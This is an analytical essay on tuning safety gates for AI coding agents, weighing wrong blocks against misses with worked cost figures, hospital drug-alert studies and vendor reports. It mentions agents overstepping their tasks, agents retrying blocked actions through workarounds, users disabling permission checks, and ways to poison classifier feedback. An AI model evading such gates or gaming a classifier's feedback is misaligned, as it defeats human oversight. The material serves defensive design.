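Wrong blocks can also weaken protection by driving users to switch the gate off. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had manually created a rule allowing some shell commands to run without asking. It says 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow every command for an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python script can do almost anything. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks.

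OpenAI has seen similar behaviour among its own staff using Codex. Trębacz and colleagues say that frustrated users switch to Full Access mode, which removes the sandbox's restrictions, or write rules that are too permissive. A "sizable minority" of internal users allowed every command beginning with "python". This account supports Anthropic's explanation, but it doesn't include exact percentages, so it's unclear whether the problem is equally common.

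If wrong blocks lead users to bypass the gate, each one costs more than the time it wastes. Suppose all the gate's rules together avert $500,000 of harm a month, and the example rule annoys users into bypassing the gate in 2% of sessions. If harm is spread evenly across sessions, the company loses $10,000 of protection a month. Divided among 720 wrong blocks, that adds about $14 to the cost of each, raising it from $5 to $19. The break-even share for $100 of harm then rises from 4.8% to about 16%. Bypassing the gate also disables its other rules, so a company could lose the protection of its production-database rule because users were annoyed by a rule about branch names.

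Fewer wrong blocks could therefore make users safer, but this depends on how the team reduces them. The example rule stops 70% of harmful actions in scope. If a quarter of harmful actions took place in sessions that bypassed it, it would stop only 52.5%. The relaxed version stops 45% even if nobody bypasses it, so relaxing the rule would still reduce protection. Even if relaxing it ended the bypassing completely, protection would rise only if more than 36% of harmful actions had taken place in bypassed sessions. Correcting a misreading is much less risky, because if engineers can remove 400 wrong blocks without losing any correct ones, any fall in bypassing would increase protection.

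The figures from Anthropic and OpenAI also don't show which rule, if any, caused the evasion. In June, manual approval was still Claude Code's default, and many prompts appeared because nobody had approved that kind of command in advance, not because a rule had found something dangerous. Some people may bypass checks because they run the agent in a disposable environment where it can't do much damage, and others out of habit. Both companies published these observations to explain a product that replaces prompts with automatic review. The data strongly support cutting pointless prompts but only weakly support relaxing any particular rule.

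To judge whether a rule leads users to turn the gate off, a team needs to record when users do so and which blocks they met beforehand. If users turn the gate off after 8% of sessions with a wrong deletion block and 2% of similar sessions without one, the deletion rule is plausibly causing some of the difference. But users who attempt many deletions may also be more inclined to bypass checks.

The team can also make the rule harder to evade. For example, Claude Code's auto mode ignores allow-rules broad enough to let arbitrary code run, though they apply again when the user leaves that mode. If the team closes one workaround without reducing wrong blocks, users will still be annoyed and may look for another.

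### Fixed thresholds

Many organisations skip the break-even calculation and set one limit for every rule. Google's Tricorder puts an analyser on probation if at least 10% of the relevant clicks are "Not useful" and may switch it off above 25%. SafeClaw's *Ongoing Policy Monitoring, Tuning, and Optimization*, a guide from the makers of a permission gate for AI agents, advises changing a rule that requires approval to an automatic "allow" once people have approved more than 90% of its requests for at least 30 days.

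Each limit is equivalent to an assumption about harm. With *C* at $5, the limits match the break-even point only at these values of *H*:

| Limit | Harm at which the limit equals the break-even point |
|---|---|
| 10% of blocks wrong | $0.56 |
| 25% of blocks wrong | $1.67 |
| 90% of blocks wrong | $45 |

The table treats "Not useful" clicks and approvals as exact measures of wrong blocks, which they aren't. It still shows that a limit can be a bad fit for a rule with a different purpose. Google's 10% limit makes sense if an unhelpful comment does nine times as much damage as a helpful one does good. That could be true of style advice, since developers who see unhelpful comments learn to ignore the rest. The same limit would switch off the example rule, even though that rule is worth $24,400 a month at $100 of harm.

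Google sets a stricter limit for checks that stop a build, allowing them no effective false positives. According to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, some serious problems are too hard to detect or fix automatically under that standard, so Google shows them as comments in code review instead. A safety team can similarly change a block to a warning, which reduces *C* without removing the rule, but also reduces *H* if people ignore the warning.

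SafeClaw's 90% limit relies on approvals, which is a worse problem than its fit with *H*. Late in their sessions, Anthropic's testers approved about 95% of dangerous commands. If reviewers were that tired, even a rule whose blocks were all correct would pass SafeClaw's test and become an automatic "allow". Reviewers might become more alert if dangerous commands kept appearing, but that isn't something to rely on. SafeClaw also warns that a rule may be needed during a security incident even if people always approve the commands it blocks in normal conditions. Waiting 30 days helps only if an incident occurs in that time.

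The same guide recommends removing any rule that has matched nothing in 90 days. But 90 days without a match is weak evidence that a rule against a rare action is unnecessary. If a dangerous action occurs once every three years on average, a rule against it has about a 92% chance of matching nothing in a given 90-day period. During that time, the rule also doesn't block users from doing anything. Removing an unused "deny" rule is less risky in SafeClaw's own product, where the action will often stay blocked because the product denies anything that no rule covers, than in a gate that allows by default, where the action would go through.

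Cisco's *Tune PII false positives* recommends a different kind of limit. The guide covers rules that look for personally identifiable information, such as credit card numbers, in an AI agent's messages. Users can write exceptions for harmless matches, such as a well-known test card number, but these should suppress no more than 20% of the matches for any type of finding. Above that, the user is in effect disabling the rule and should rewrite it.

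This is sensible maintenance advice, but the suppression rate doesn't show whether the rule is worth having. Suppose engineers wrote perfect exceptions for all 720 wrong blocks in the running example. They would suppress 72% of matches, far over the limit, yet the rule would still stop the same 280 harmful actions and would make no wrong blocks. Exceptions that suppressed only 5% of matches would be disastrous if those matches included the one real leak. A high suppression rate is a good reason for an engineer to read the exceptions, because a long list of them is easy to get wrong.

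The best argument for fixed limits is that people who write analysers can plan for a limit they know in advance, and the platform team doesn't have to renegotiate it for every analyser. Sadowski and colleagues found a set policy "invaluable" for making expectations clear to these writers. They also say the writers are highly motivated to fix problems, because they take pride in their work and their analysers could be switched off.

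The break-even formula, by contrast, lets people defend a bad rule by raising their estimate of *H*, the harm each correct block averts. If *C* is $5, someone can justify a rule that is wrong 99% of the time by claiming that *H* is $500, or one that is wrong 99.9% of the time by claiming only $5,000. People are likely to believe such claims about rules they wrote. Google avoided this argument in code review by abolishing severity ratings for analysis results and trying to show only important ones. That works when the stakes are fairly similar, but a safety gate has to cover risks as different as an untidy branch and damage to a customer database.

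A reasonable compromise is to set limits for a few levels of severity and have someone other than the rule's author assign the level before anyone sees the results. Crossing a limit should trigger a review of the rule rather than an automatic change. Google seems to have followed a similar practice, since the Tricorder team seldom enforced its 25% limit immediately. The team also worried less about a temporary rise in false positives if the analyser affected few developers.

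### Drug alerts that doctors wanted to turn off

Hospitals have tried to choose rules for removal by asking the people who override them. *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2008) studied a large teaching hospital in Rotterdam whose doctors had often complained of too many alerts. In October 2005, doctors there overrode 1,963 drug-interaction alerts of 86 kinds. The researchers selected 24 kinds that accounted for 72% of those overrides. They showed printed screenshots of the alerts to 24 people (six each of internists, cardiologists, surgeons and hospital pharmacists) and asked whether the hospital could safely turn each alert off for everyone. They asked again after showing each alert's full text.

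No alert had unanimous support for removal. A warning about giving insulin with certain beta-blockers had the most, with 13 of 24 votes, and two others got 12. People favoured turning the alert off for the whole hospital in 145 of the 576 judgements (25%). Reading the full text changed only 14 answers.

The results for individual alerts show why override counts are a poor guide:

| Alert | Overrides in the month | Votes to turn it off, out of 24 |
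|---|---|---|
| ACE inhibitor with a diuretic | 312 | 7 |
| Selective beta-blocker with insulin | 160 | 13 |
| Two drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm | 154 | 0 |
| Potassium with a potassium-saving diuretic | 41 | 11 |

The heart-rhythm alert was the third most frequently overridden of the 24, but nobody wanted it turned off. Respondents considered the danger serious and largely unfamiliar, and thought that following the alert's advice could prevent it. Across the 24 alerts, the number of overrides had a correlation of 0.44 with the number of people who wanted the alert off, though with so few alerts the true correlation could be anywhere from near zero to about 0.7. The official seriousness rating had no correlation with how many people wanted an alert off, which is worrying. People seemed to vote against the alerts they knew best, whether or not those were the least dangerous.

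Van der Sijs and colleagues point out that knowing an alert well isn't a good reason to remove it. They cite a British study in which 57% of prescribing errors came from carrying out a correct plan incorrectly, often because the doctor was busy or interrupted. A doctor who knows that two drugs interact can still forget that the patient is taking one of them. Junior doctors proposed more removals than senior ones, and more often gave as their reason that they never acted on the alert. That could mean either that the alert was useless or that they should have acted on it.

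The main obstacle was that an alert could be redundant in one department and necessary in another. Internists and cardiologists often wanted to drop potassium alerts because they routinely measured patients' potassium levels. Surgeons admitted they did not, and wanted to keep those alerts. Surgeons wanted some other alerts off, but in 94% of those cases they felt able to decide only for their own specialty, so they cast only 5 of the 145 votes for hospital-wide removal. The hospital's software could turn an alert off only for everyone, so van der Sijs and colleagues concluded that removal wasn't feasible.

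The study collected opinions from 24 volunteers in one hospital and did not test the effect of turning an alert off. Its conclusion also depends on the limits of that hospital's software. *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts* reports better prospects for removing alerts at another hospital. It recommends turning off four alerts and refining others in 14 ways, and estimates that these changes would eliminate 32% of irrelevant alerts. Most of the recommendations are refinements, which fits the Rotterdam finding that few alerts are useless everywhere.

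For a coding agent, the equivalent is to relax a rule only where its blocks are nearly always wrong. Suppose 600 of the example rule's blocks come from practice projects and 400 from projects that other people depend on:

| Project | Wrong blocks | Correct blocks | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 597 | 3 | 0.5% |
| Shared | 123 | 277 | 69% |

At $100 of harm, the break-even share is 4.8%. The team should keep the rule for shared projects but stop applying it to practice projects, which would save about $3,000 a month in wrong blocks and let through $300 of harm. The wrong-block share would fall from 72% to 31% with almost no loss of protection. Google similarly lets a team choose optional checks for its own project.

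### Rules that feedback cannot relax

Some rules should not be relaxed, however often people object to them. Anthropic calls its version *hard denies*. For example, auto mode's classifier is supposed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do it anyway has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Organisations can add their own hard denies for actions they never want the gate to allow, even when a user requests them.

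The break-even calculation explains much of the case for such exemptions. When a single leak could cost $50,000 or more, no realistic number of reviews can show that the rule is unnecessary. The people who send feedback are also rarely the ones whose data would leak. Attackers could also exploit the feedback. If a gate relaxed its upload rule after 100 approvals, someone could approve 100 harmless uploads and then send the customer database.

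A rule that is exempt from relaxation should still be open to correction. A command to publish code may be routine if it goes to the team's private repository but a leak if it goes to a public one, so Anthropic made the gate check whether the destination is public, private or trusted before the command runs. A change like this can remove wrong blocks without permitting any leaks. Better information can also reduce misses. After Apollo Research's tests, Anthropic strengthened the classifier mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects, and the miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Anthropic doesn't say how many more acceptable actions the stronger version blocks.

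A hard deny still works only when the classifier recognises the action. It also gives a determined user a reason to leave auto mode, which removes the classifier's other protections. The list of exempt rules should therefore be short. Each exempt rule needs a named owner, such as the security team, who can change it after an incident or a system redesign, but not because of the number of complaints.

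### A decision table

The table below compares the wrong-block share with its break-even value, *H* / (*C* + *H*). For example, if the harm (*H*) is $100 and a wrong block costs $5 (*C*), the break-even value is 95.2%. Evidence is strong if it comes from a random sample, the team has checked its reviewers' accuracy, and the interval for the wrong-block share lies entirely on one side of the break-even value.

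The audit in the running example put the wrong-block share between 64% and 80%. At $100 of harm, the break-even value is 95.2%, which is above the whole interval, so the team can rule out retiring the rule and consider tightening it. At $10 of harm, the break-even value is 67%, which lies inside the interval, so the team can't yet tell whether the rule's benefits exceed its costs. More reviews are worthwhile in that case, because another 100 at $5 each would cost $500, while a wrong decision could cost up to about $2,000 a month.

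| Severity of harm | Wrong-block share | Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Seems high | Weak: only appeals, or reviewers whose accuracy nobody has measured | Collect more data |
| Minor and reversible | Above break-even | Strong | Relax, or retire if no narrower version would pay |
| Minor and reversible | Close to break-even | Interval includes the break-even value | Collect more data, if the reviews cost less than a wrong decision |
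| Minor or serious | Below break-even | Strong, and the blocks that a stricter version would add would not pay | Keep |
| Minor or serious | Below break-even | Strong, and the blocks that a stricter version would add would pay | Tighten |
| Serious but recoverable | Above break-even in one setting only | Strong in each setting | Relax in that setting and keep elsewhere |
| Severe, irreversible or mainly harmful to other people | High, with no correct block found | Any number of reviews the team can afford | Keep, and correct misreadings |
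| Severe, irreversible or mainly harmful to other people | Any | One confirmed miss | Tighten, or add a second check |

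## Changing a rule and checking the result

A team that decides to relax a rule can do it in several ways, and some let through much more harm than others. In the example, the team could remove many of the rule's 720 wrong blocks by giving the rule better information, exempting certain branches or switching the rule off. The safest choice is usually the least permissive change that addresses the cause of the wrong blocks.

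### Eight possible changes

The table lists changes from least to most permissive. The order is approximate, since a carelessly written exception can let through more than a well-run approval process.

| Change | When it fits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer message | The rule is right, but users misunderstand it | The explanation also helps people get around the rule |
| More context for the rule | The rule misreads actions because it lacks a fact, such as who owns a branch | The added information is false, or an attacker planted it |
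| Narrower scope | Wrong blocks cluster in one setting, such as practice projects | Someone later does risky work in that setting |
| Named exception | One known user, target or task is acceptable | Circumstances change and the exception stays |
| Second check on blocked actions | The rule fires on slight suspicion, and a slower check can tell the cases apart | The second check also releases some harmful actions |
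| Approval instead of refusal | The right person may accept the risk | People approve by reflex |
| Logging only | The harm is minor or reversible, and somebody reads the log | Nothing stops a harmful action |
| Removal | Correct blocks are too rare to justify the wrong ones | Nobody notices if the harm returns |

In the running example, reviewers attributed 430 overturned blocks to misreadings, 230 to exceptions and 70 to accepted risks. The natural remedy for the misreadings is more context. For the exceptions, it is to narrow the rule's scope or name the exceptions in it. The 70 accepted risks were blocked correctly, so the rule can stay as it is, but those users need a quick way to approve the action.

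Making a safeguard visible to users can increase false positives. In June 2026, Anthropic released a model called Fable 5 that gave weaker help with requests about developing advanced AI models, without telling the user. According to Futurism's *Anthropic Was So Concerned About Its New Mythos-Based Model's Power*, AI researchers objected so strongly that Anthropic quickly agreed to make these safeguards visible. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, the company warned that visible safeguards are easier to work around, so keeping them robust would mean more false positives until the classifiers improved.

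More context doesn't always improve a classifier. Anthropic tried giving auto mode's classifier different parts of the session. Given only the agent's tool calls, it missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Adding the user's messages fixed that problem. Adding the agent's own messages and the results of its tool calls made the classifier worse on real harmful cases, perhaps because a longer transcript is harder to read and gives the agent's account of events more influence. A list of the company's own servers and storage is a safer kind of context. By default, the classifier trusts only the project the user is working in, so it can mistake an upload to the company's own storage for a leak until someone adds that storage to the list.

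OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a guide to the automatic reviewer in Codex, recommends sending fewer requests to the reviewer when too many of them are mundane. A company can let the agent write to one more folder, or allow commands that begin with "cargo test", which runs a project's tests. The guide advises against broader rules, such as allowing every command that begins with "python".

Whether a rule holds an action for approval or only logs it should depend on how serious the risk is. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, one clinician considered false positives tolerable for more serious risks, and another accepted a prominent alert when the safety risk was higher.

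### Anthropic's two-stage classifier

Auto mode's classifier, for example, uses a second check. The first stage answers only yes or no, without reasoning, and is instructed to err towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reads the same material and reasons about it before deciding.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate, 10,000 real actions by employees' agents | 8.5% | 0.4% |
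| Miss rate, 52 real cases of an agent overstepping | 6.6% | 17% |
| Miss rate, 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage runs only on flagged actions, so it can release a block but not add one. It released about 95% of the wrong blocks, along with about 11% of the correct blocks in the real cases and 4% in the synthetic ones.

The figures for the real cases are imprecise because there are only 52 cases. The 17% miss rate has a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The 11% is five or six releases out of 48 or 49 correct blocks, so the true figure could be from about 5% to 24%. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the first stage, so both miss rates may be higher on new cases. The synthetic leaks show the same pattern, with misses rising from 18 to 57.

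The second stage is worthwhile if the wrong blocks it removes cost more than the misses it adds. At the running example's base rate, with 99,600 acceptable actions and 400 harmful ones, it would remove about 8,070 wrong blocks and add about 42 misses, or one more miss for every 194 wrong blocks removed. If each wrong block costs $5, the second stage saves money as long as the average harmful action it releases does less than about $970 of damage. If harmful actions were ten times rarer, that limit would be about ten times higher.

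### When the agent can try again

The $5 figure is for a block that a developer has to deal with, but auto mode sends the refusal back to the agent with a reason and an instruction to look for a safer way. If the retry costs 10 cents in computing and delay, the limit falls from $970 to about $19, so a stricter rule is easier to justify.

They also make long tasks possible. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, an agent that takes 200 acceptable actions has a 55% chance of being wrongly blocked at least once, assuming the errors are independent. If every block ended the task, more than half of such tasks would fail because of a wrong block.

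Some refusals still stop the work, as three of Codex's seven did in OpenAI's illustration. If wrong blocks split in the same proportion, and each costs 10 cents when the agent recovers and $5 when the block interrupts someone, the average cost is $2.20 per wrong block, nearly all of it from the interruptions.

A retry can also cause the same harm by another route, such as the unchecked file edits in the AmPermBench tests. OpenAI tells Codex not to pursue the blocked outcome through a workaround and to continue only with a "materially safer alternative". Codex stops the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. A team that counts recoveries should check that the agent reached an acceptable result, because it could otherwise count a successful evasion as an easy recovery.

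### Testing a change

A team can test a new version in stages, starting with tests that cannot affect users:

1. Replay it on past blocks that a reference review has already judged. This shows which wrong blocks the change removes and which correct ones it loses. A stricter version also needs a replay on passed actions, because its new blocks will come from those.
2. Run it on harmful cases that nobody used to write or tune it, whether real incidents, planted cases or synthetic ones.
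3. Run it silently beside the old version. The old version still decides what happens, while the gate logs what the new one would have done.
4. Release it to a small, randomly chosen share of users.
5. Compare those users with everyone else over the same weeks.
6. Roll it back if the results cross limits that the team set before the release.

Replay depends on the saved context described earlier, and it tests only one decision at a time. The log doesn't show what the agent would have done next if the new version had allowed a blocked action.

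Silent running makes reviews more useful because the team needs to judge only the actions on which the versions disagree. Of the 1,000 actions the example rule blocks, the relaxed version would allow 400 acceptable ones and 100 harmful ones. If the team reviews 100 of these 500 at random and finds 20 harmful, it can estimate that the relaxed version would add between about 67 and 144 misses a month. A random review of 100 passed actions would most likely find no misses.

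The team also needs a partial release, because a silent version can't show how people and agents respond to it. The release should assign each user, not each action, to a version. Otherwise, an agent that the old version blocked could retry the same command and get the new version.

With 5% of the traffic, the relaxed version would see about 5,000 actions a month, only 20 of them harmful. It would miss about 11 of these, compared with 6 for the current version, and perhaps nobody would notice most of the misses. A small release is therefore better at revealing serious malfunctions than a modest rise in misses. The team would expect about 25 blocks, so it could roll back if there were fewer than 10 or more than 40. It could also roll back if more than a set number of users switched off the gate, or after any serious incident that the old version would have prevented. The team should keep the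 old version running silently for users who have the new one, so that it can identify such incidents.

Comparing users under the old and new rules over the same weeks keeps any month-to-month change in the mix of actions from distorting the result. It also avoids exaggerating the improvement through regression to the mean, as a comparison with the bad month that prompted the change would.

Rolling back a rule is quick only if the team has kept everything the old version used. Optimizely's *Restore a previous guardrail version* describes a product that saves every change to a rule as a permanent version. Restoring one creates a copy with the same rule text, block message, training data and trained model, so the team doesn't have to retrain the classifier.

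### Comparing two versions on the same cases

Running both versions on the same harmful cases is a *paired comparison*. It is usually more precise than testing them on separate sets, because neither version can get easier cases by luck. The evidence comes from the cases that one version catches and the other misses. If the versions are equally good, each of these disagreements is as likely to favour one as the other. In 1947, McNemar published a test based on this idea.

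Suppose the old version misses 30 of 100 harmful cases and the new one misses 36. If the new version misses the same 30 plus six more, all six disagreements favour the old version. Chance would produce such a one-sided result only about 3% of the time. But the same totals could come from 16 disagreements in favour of the old version and 10 in favour of the new. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven 33% of the time, so it would be weak evidence of a difference. A team that kept only the totals couldn't tell which of these had happened.

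Researchers usually call a result significant if chance would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. If a new version only adds misses, the increase is significant only if there are at least six, because five would have a 6% probability by chance. Anthropic's increase from 6.6% to 17% was five or six extra misses, so even a miss rate that more than doubled would be borderline.

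A finding of "no significant rise in misses" can therefore be very weak evidence that misses haven't risen. Suppose a new version lets through an extra 5% of all harmful actions, or 20 more a month in the running example. On a test set of 52 cases, it would add the six or more misses needed for a significant result only about 4% of the time.

It is better to decide before the test how large a rise in the share of harmful actions let through would be acceptable, then check whether the result rules out a larger one. By the rule of three, if a new version adds no misses on *n* harmful cases, the 95% upper limit on the share of harmful actions it newly lets through is about 3/*n*. Ruling out a five-point rise therefore takes about 60 cases with no new misses, and ruling out a one-point rise takes about 300. With one new miss, those numbers increase to about 95 and 470. A team with only 20 harmful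 cases can't rule out a rise smaller than about 14 points, even if the new version adds no misses.

### Vanderbilt's Clickbusters

McCoy, Russo and colleagues, in *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support*, describe a programme that changed many rules at once. Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville had 419 alerts in use, which fired 488,425 times a week. Of those firings, 42,982 interrupted clinicians, who accepted only 9.1% of them. Volunteers in a contest called Clickbusters chose alerts to investigate and improve, in two rounds of about three months each in 2020.

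Each volunteer followed ten steps. They studied the alert's logic and history, how often people accepted it, a sample of the times it fired and users' comments. They then read the medical evidence, discussed possible changes with the people affected, tested the new version and checked the results after release. The instructions recommend making only a few changes at a time, keeping old versions in case the change has to be undone and confirming on release day that the change has reached the live system.

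The volunteers reviewed 84 alerts. They turned off 10, modified 42 and left 32 unchanged. One volunteer narrowed an alert about bronchiolitis in children. Another replaced an interrupting alert about children's high blood pressure with a marker next to the reading in the patient's chart.

McCoy and colleagues put the total reduction at 71,227 firings a week, or about 15%. More than half, 40,813, came from turning off one unnecessary alert about managing chronic illness. The 71,227 firings can't all have been interruptive alerts, because that is more than the number of interruptive firings before the programme began. The medical centre's own news service (VUMC, 2022) wrongly describes them all as interruptive.

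The estimated reduction may also be somewhat too high because of how the researchers allowed for other causes. Unchanged alerts also fired less often, by 20% in their example, so the researchers attributed only 80% of the fall in changed alerts to the changes. Suppose a modified alert fell from 1,000 firings to 700. The researchers would attribute 240 of the 300 to the modification. But the alert would have fallen to 800 without it, so the real effect is only 100. Both calculations give the same result for alerts that volunteers turned off, including the largest one.

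McCoy and colleagues didn't report whether patients came to any harm. They recommend monitoring related measures of care after a change, but their published results cover only how many alerts changed and how often they fired. When an alert fires less often, doctors may be spared unnecessary interruptions or may miss warnings about real dangers. The programme shows that people who receive alerts can find many worth changing, and that checking the alerts that fire most often first can remove a lot of alerts quickly, but it doesn't show that the changes were safe.

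A later study at the same hospital, *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support*, used machine learning on the alert records from 2019 to suggest narrower conditions. The suggestions that experts approved could have eliminated 9.3% of alerts, though this figure also measures volume rather than harm. Some of the suggestions matched changes that staff had since made by hand.

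### Fable 5's classifiers

Anthropic both tightened and loosened the safety classifiers on Fable 5 during the summer of 2026. When a classifier fires, a less capable model answers instead, so the user loses some quality but can still get an answer. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes the same approach for suspicious cybersecurity requests, which may go to an older model.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June with almost all biology questions blocked. It thought the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and it accepted many wrong blocks so that it could release the model for other uses. Users complained within days. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* reports that a company spokesperson acknowledged the safeguards were too strict.

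Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced the loosening on 7 August. Staff rewrote the classifier's written rules to describe the allowed harmless uses in more detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier on new data. In Anthropic's tests, biology requests went to the weaker model about 85% less often. The company says it verified that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful material and on research with both good and dangerous uses, but it gives no miss rate.

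The 85% figure is the fall in total blocks, correct and wrong combined. If the new version kept every correct block, at least 85% of the old version's blocks must have been wrong. That is plausible for a classifier that blocked nearly all of biology, but the total isn't enough to confirm it. Suppose the old version made 1,000 blocks, 100 of them correct. An 85% fall would leave 150 blocks whether the new version kept all 100 correct ones or only 50.

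Anthropic had tightened another classifier a few weeks earlier. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and the US government imposed export controls on the model after learning of their report. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a new classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. In both announcements, Anthropic gives a figure for the problem it set out to solve but not for the other kind of error, so readers can't judge either tradeoff.

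Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity for a later model. Some of this improvement comes from a more permissive policy rather than better detection, because users may now search for vulnerabilities, though not develop exploits. When a team changes what it considers acceptable, it should judge the old and new versions by the same definition and report separately how many blocks disappeared because of the new policy.

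### Who should approve a change

The people who report wrong blocks usually gain from having fewer of them. They should be able to propose a change, but whoever is responsible for what the rule protects should decide whether to make it. Clickbusters kept these roles apart. Volunteers could win up to $250 for points that depended partly on how often an alert fired, and a separate prize for removing the most clicks. But according to VUMC, the programme's sponsors or the hospital's clinical committees decided on the recommended changes.

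A security team has the opposite incentive, to keep the rule strict, because it will be blamed for a leak but seldom for the time a developer loses to a wrong block. Whoever decides should therefore see estimates of how many wrong blocks the change would remove and how many misses it would add, with uncertainty intervals for both. The record of the decision should include these estimates and the approver's name.

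The software can enforce the same division. OpenAI lets individual users write their own policy for Codex's reviewer, but a policy set by the company takes precedence.

People can also manipulate feedback. Anthropic invites users to report requests that it has mistakenly flagged and uses the reports to tune its classifiers. Someone trying to weaken a classifier could report harmful requests worded to look innocent. A reviewer should therefore decide whether each reported block was wrong, and a report alone should never be treated as a correct answer for training.

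Random sampling prevents attackers from choosing which blocks the team reviews, but they can still add blocks to the pool being sampled. If someone uses several accounts to trigger the example rule with 2,000 harmless commands in a month, the rule will have 2,720 wrong blocks out of 3,000, and even a perfect audit would put its wrong-block share at 91% instead of 72%. The team can reduce this problem by limiting how many blocks each user can contribute and by checking whether a few new accounts produced most of the increase.

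### Exceptions with an owner and an end date

An exception is correct only while the facts behind it remain true. A throwaway branch can become the basis of a product, and a trusted storage location can pass to another company. Someone is more likely to notice such a change if each exception has a named owner and expires on a set date unless the owner renews it. A team that grants ten exceptions a month will have 360 after three years if none expires. If each lasts 90 days, the team will have about 30, which one person can read in an afternoon.

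The exception should also specify who may use it and for what. OpenAI's Trusted Access programme relaxes some checks for approved security and biology work. According to OpenAI, organisations that manage their own workspaces can use the cybersecurity version only for approved internal users and workflows, and can't extend it to their customers. Other safeguards still apply.

Codex has an even narrower kind of exception. If Auto-review denies an action, the user can open a list of up to ten recent denials and approve one. According to OpenAI, the approval covers only that exact action, for one retry in the same context. Auto-review then checks the action again, with the user's approval included in the information it reviews, and can still deny it if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

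Approving a single retry doesn't change the rule, so the next similar action gets the same check. The approval ends after the retry, so nobody has to remember to cancel it. Each approval also gives the team another overturned block to examine. If users keep approving the same harmless command, the team can consider a permanent correction and test it like any other change.
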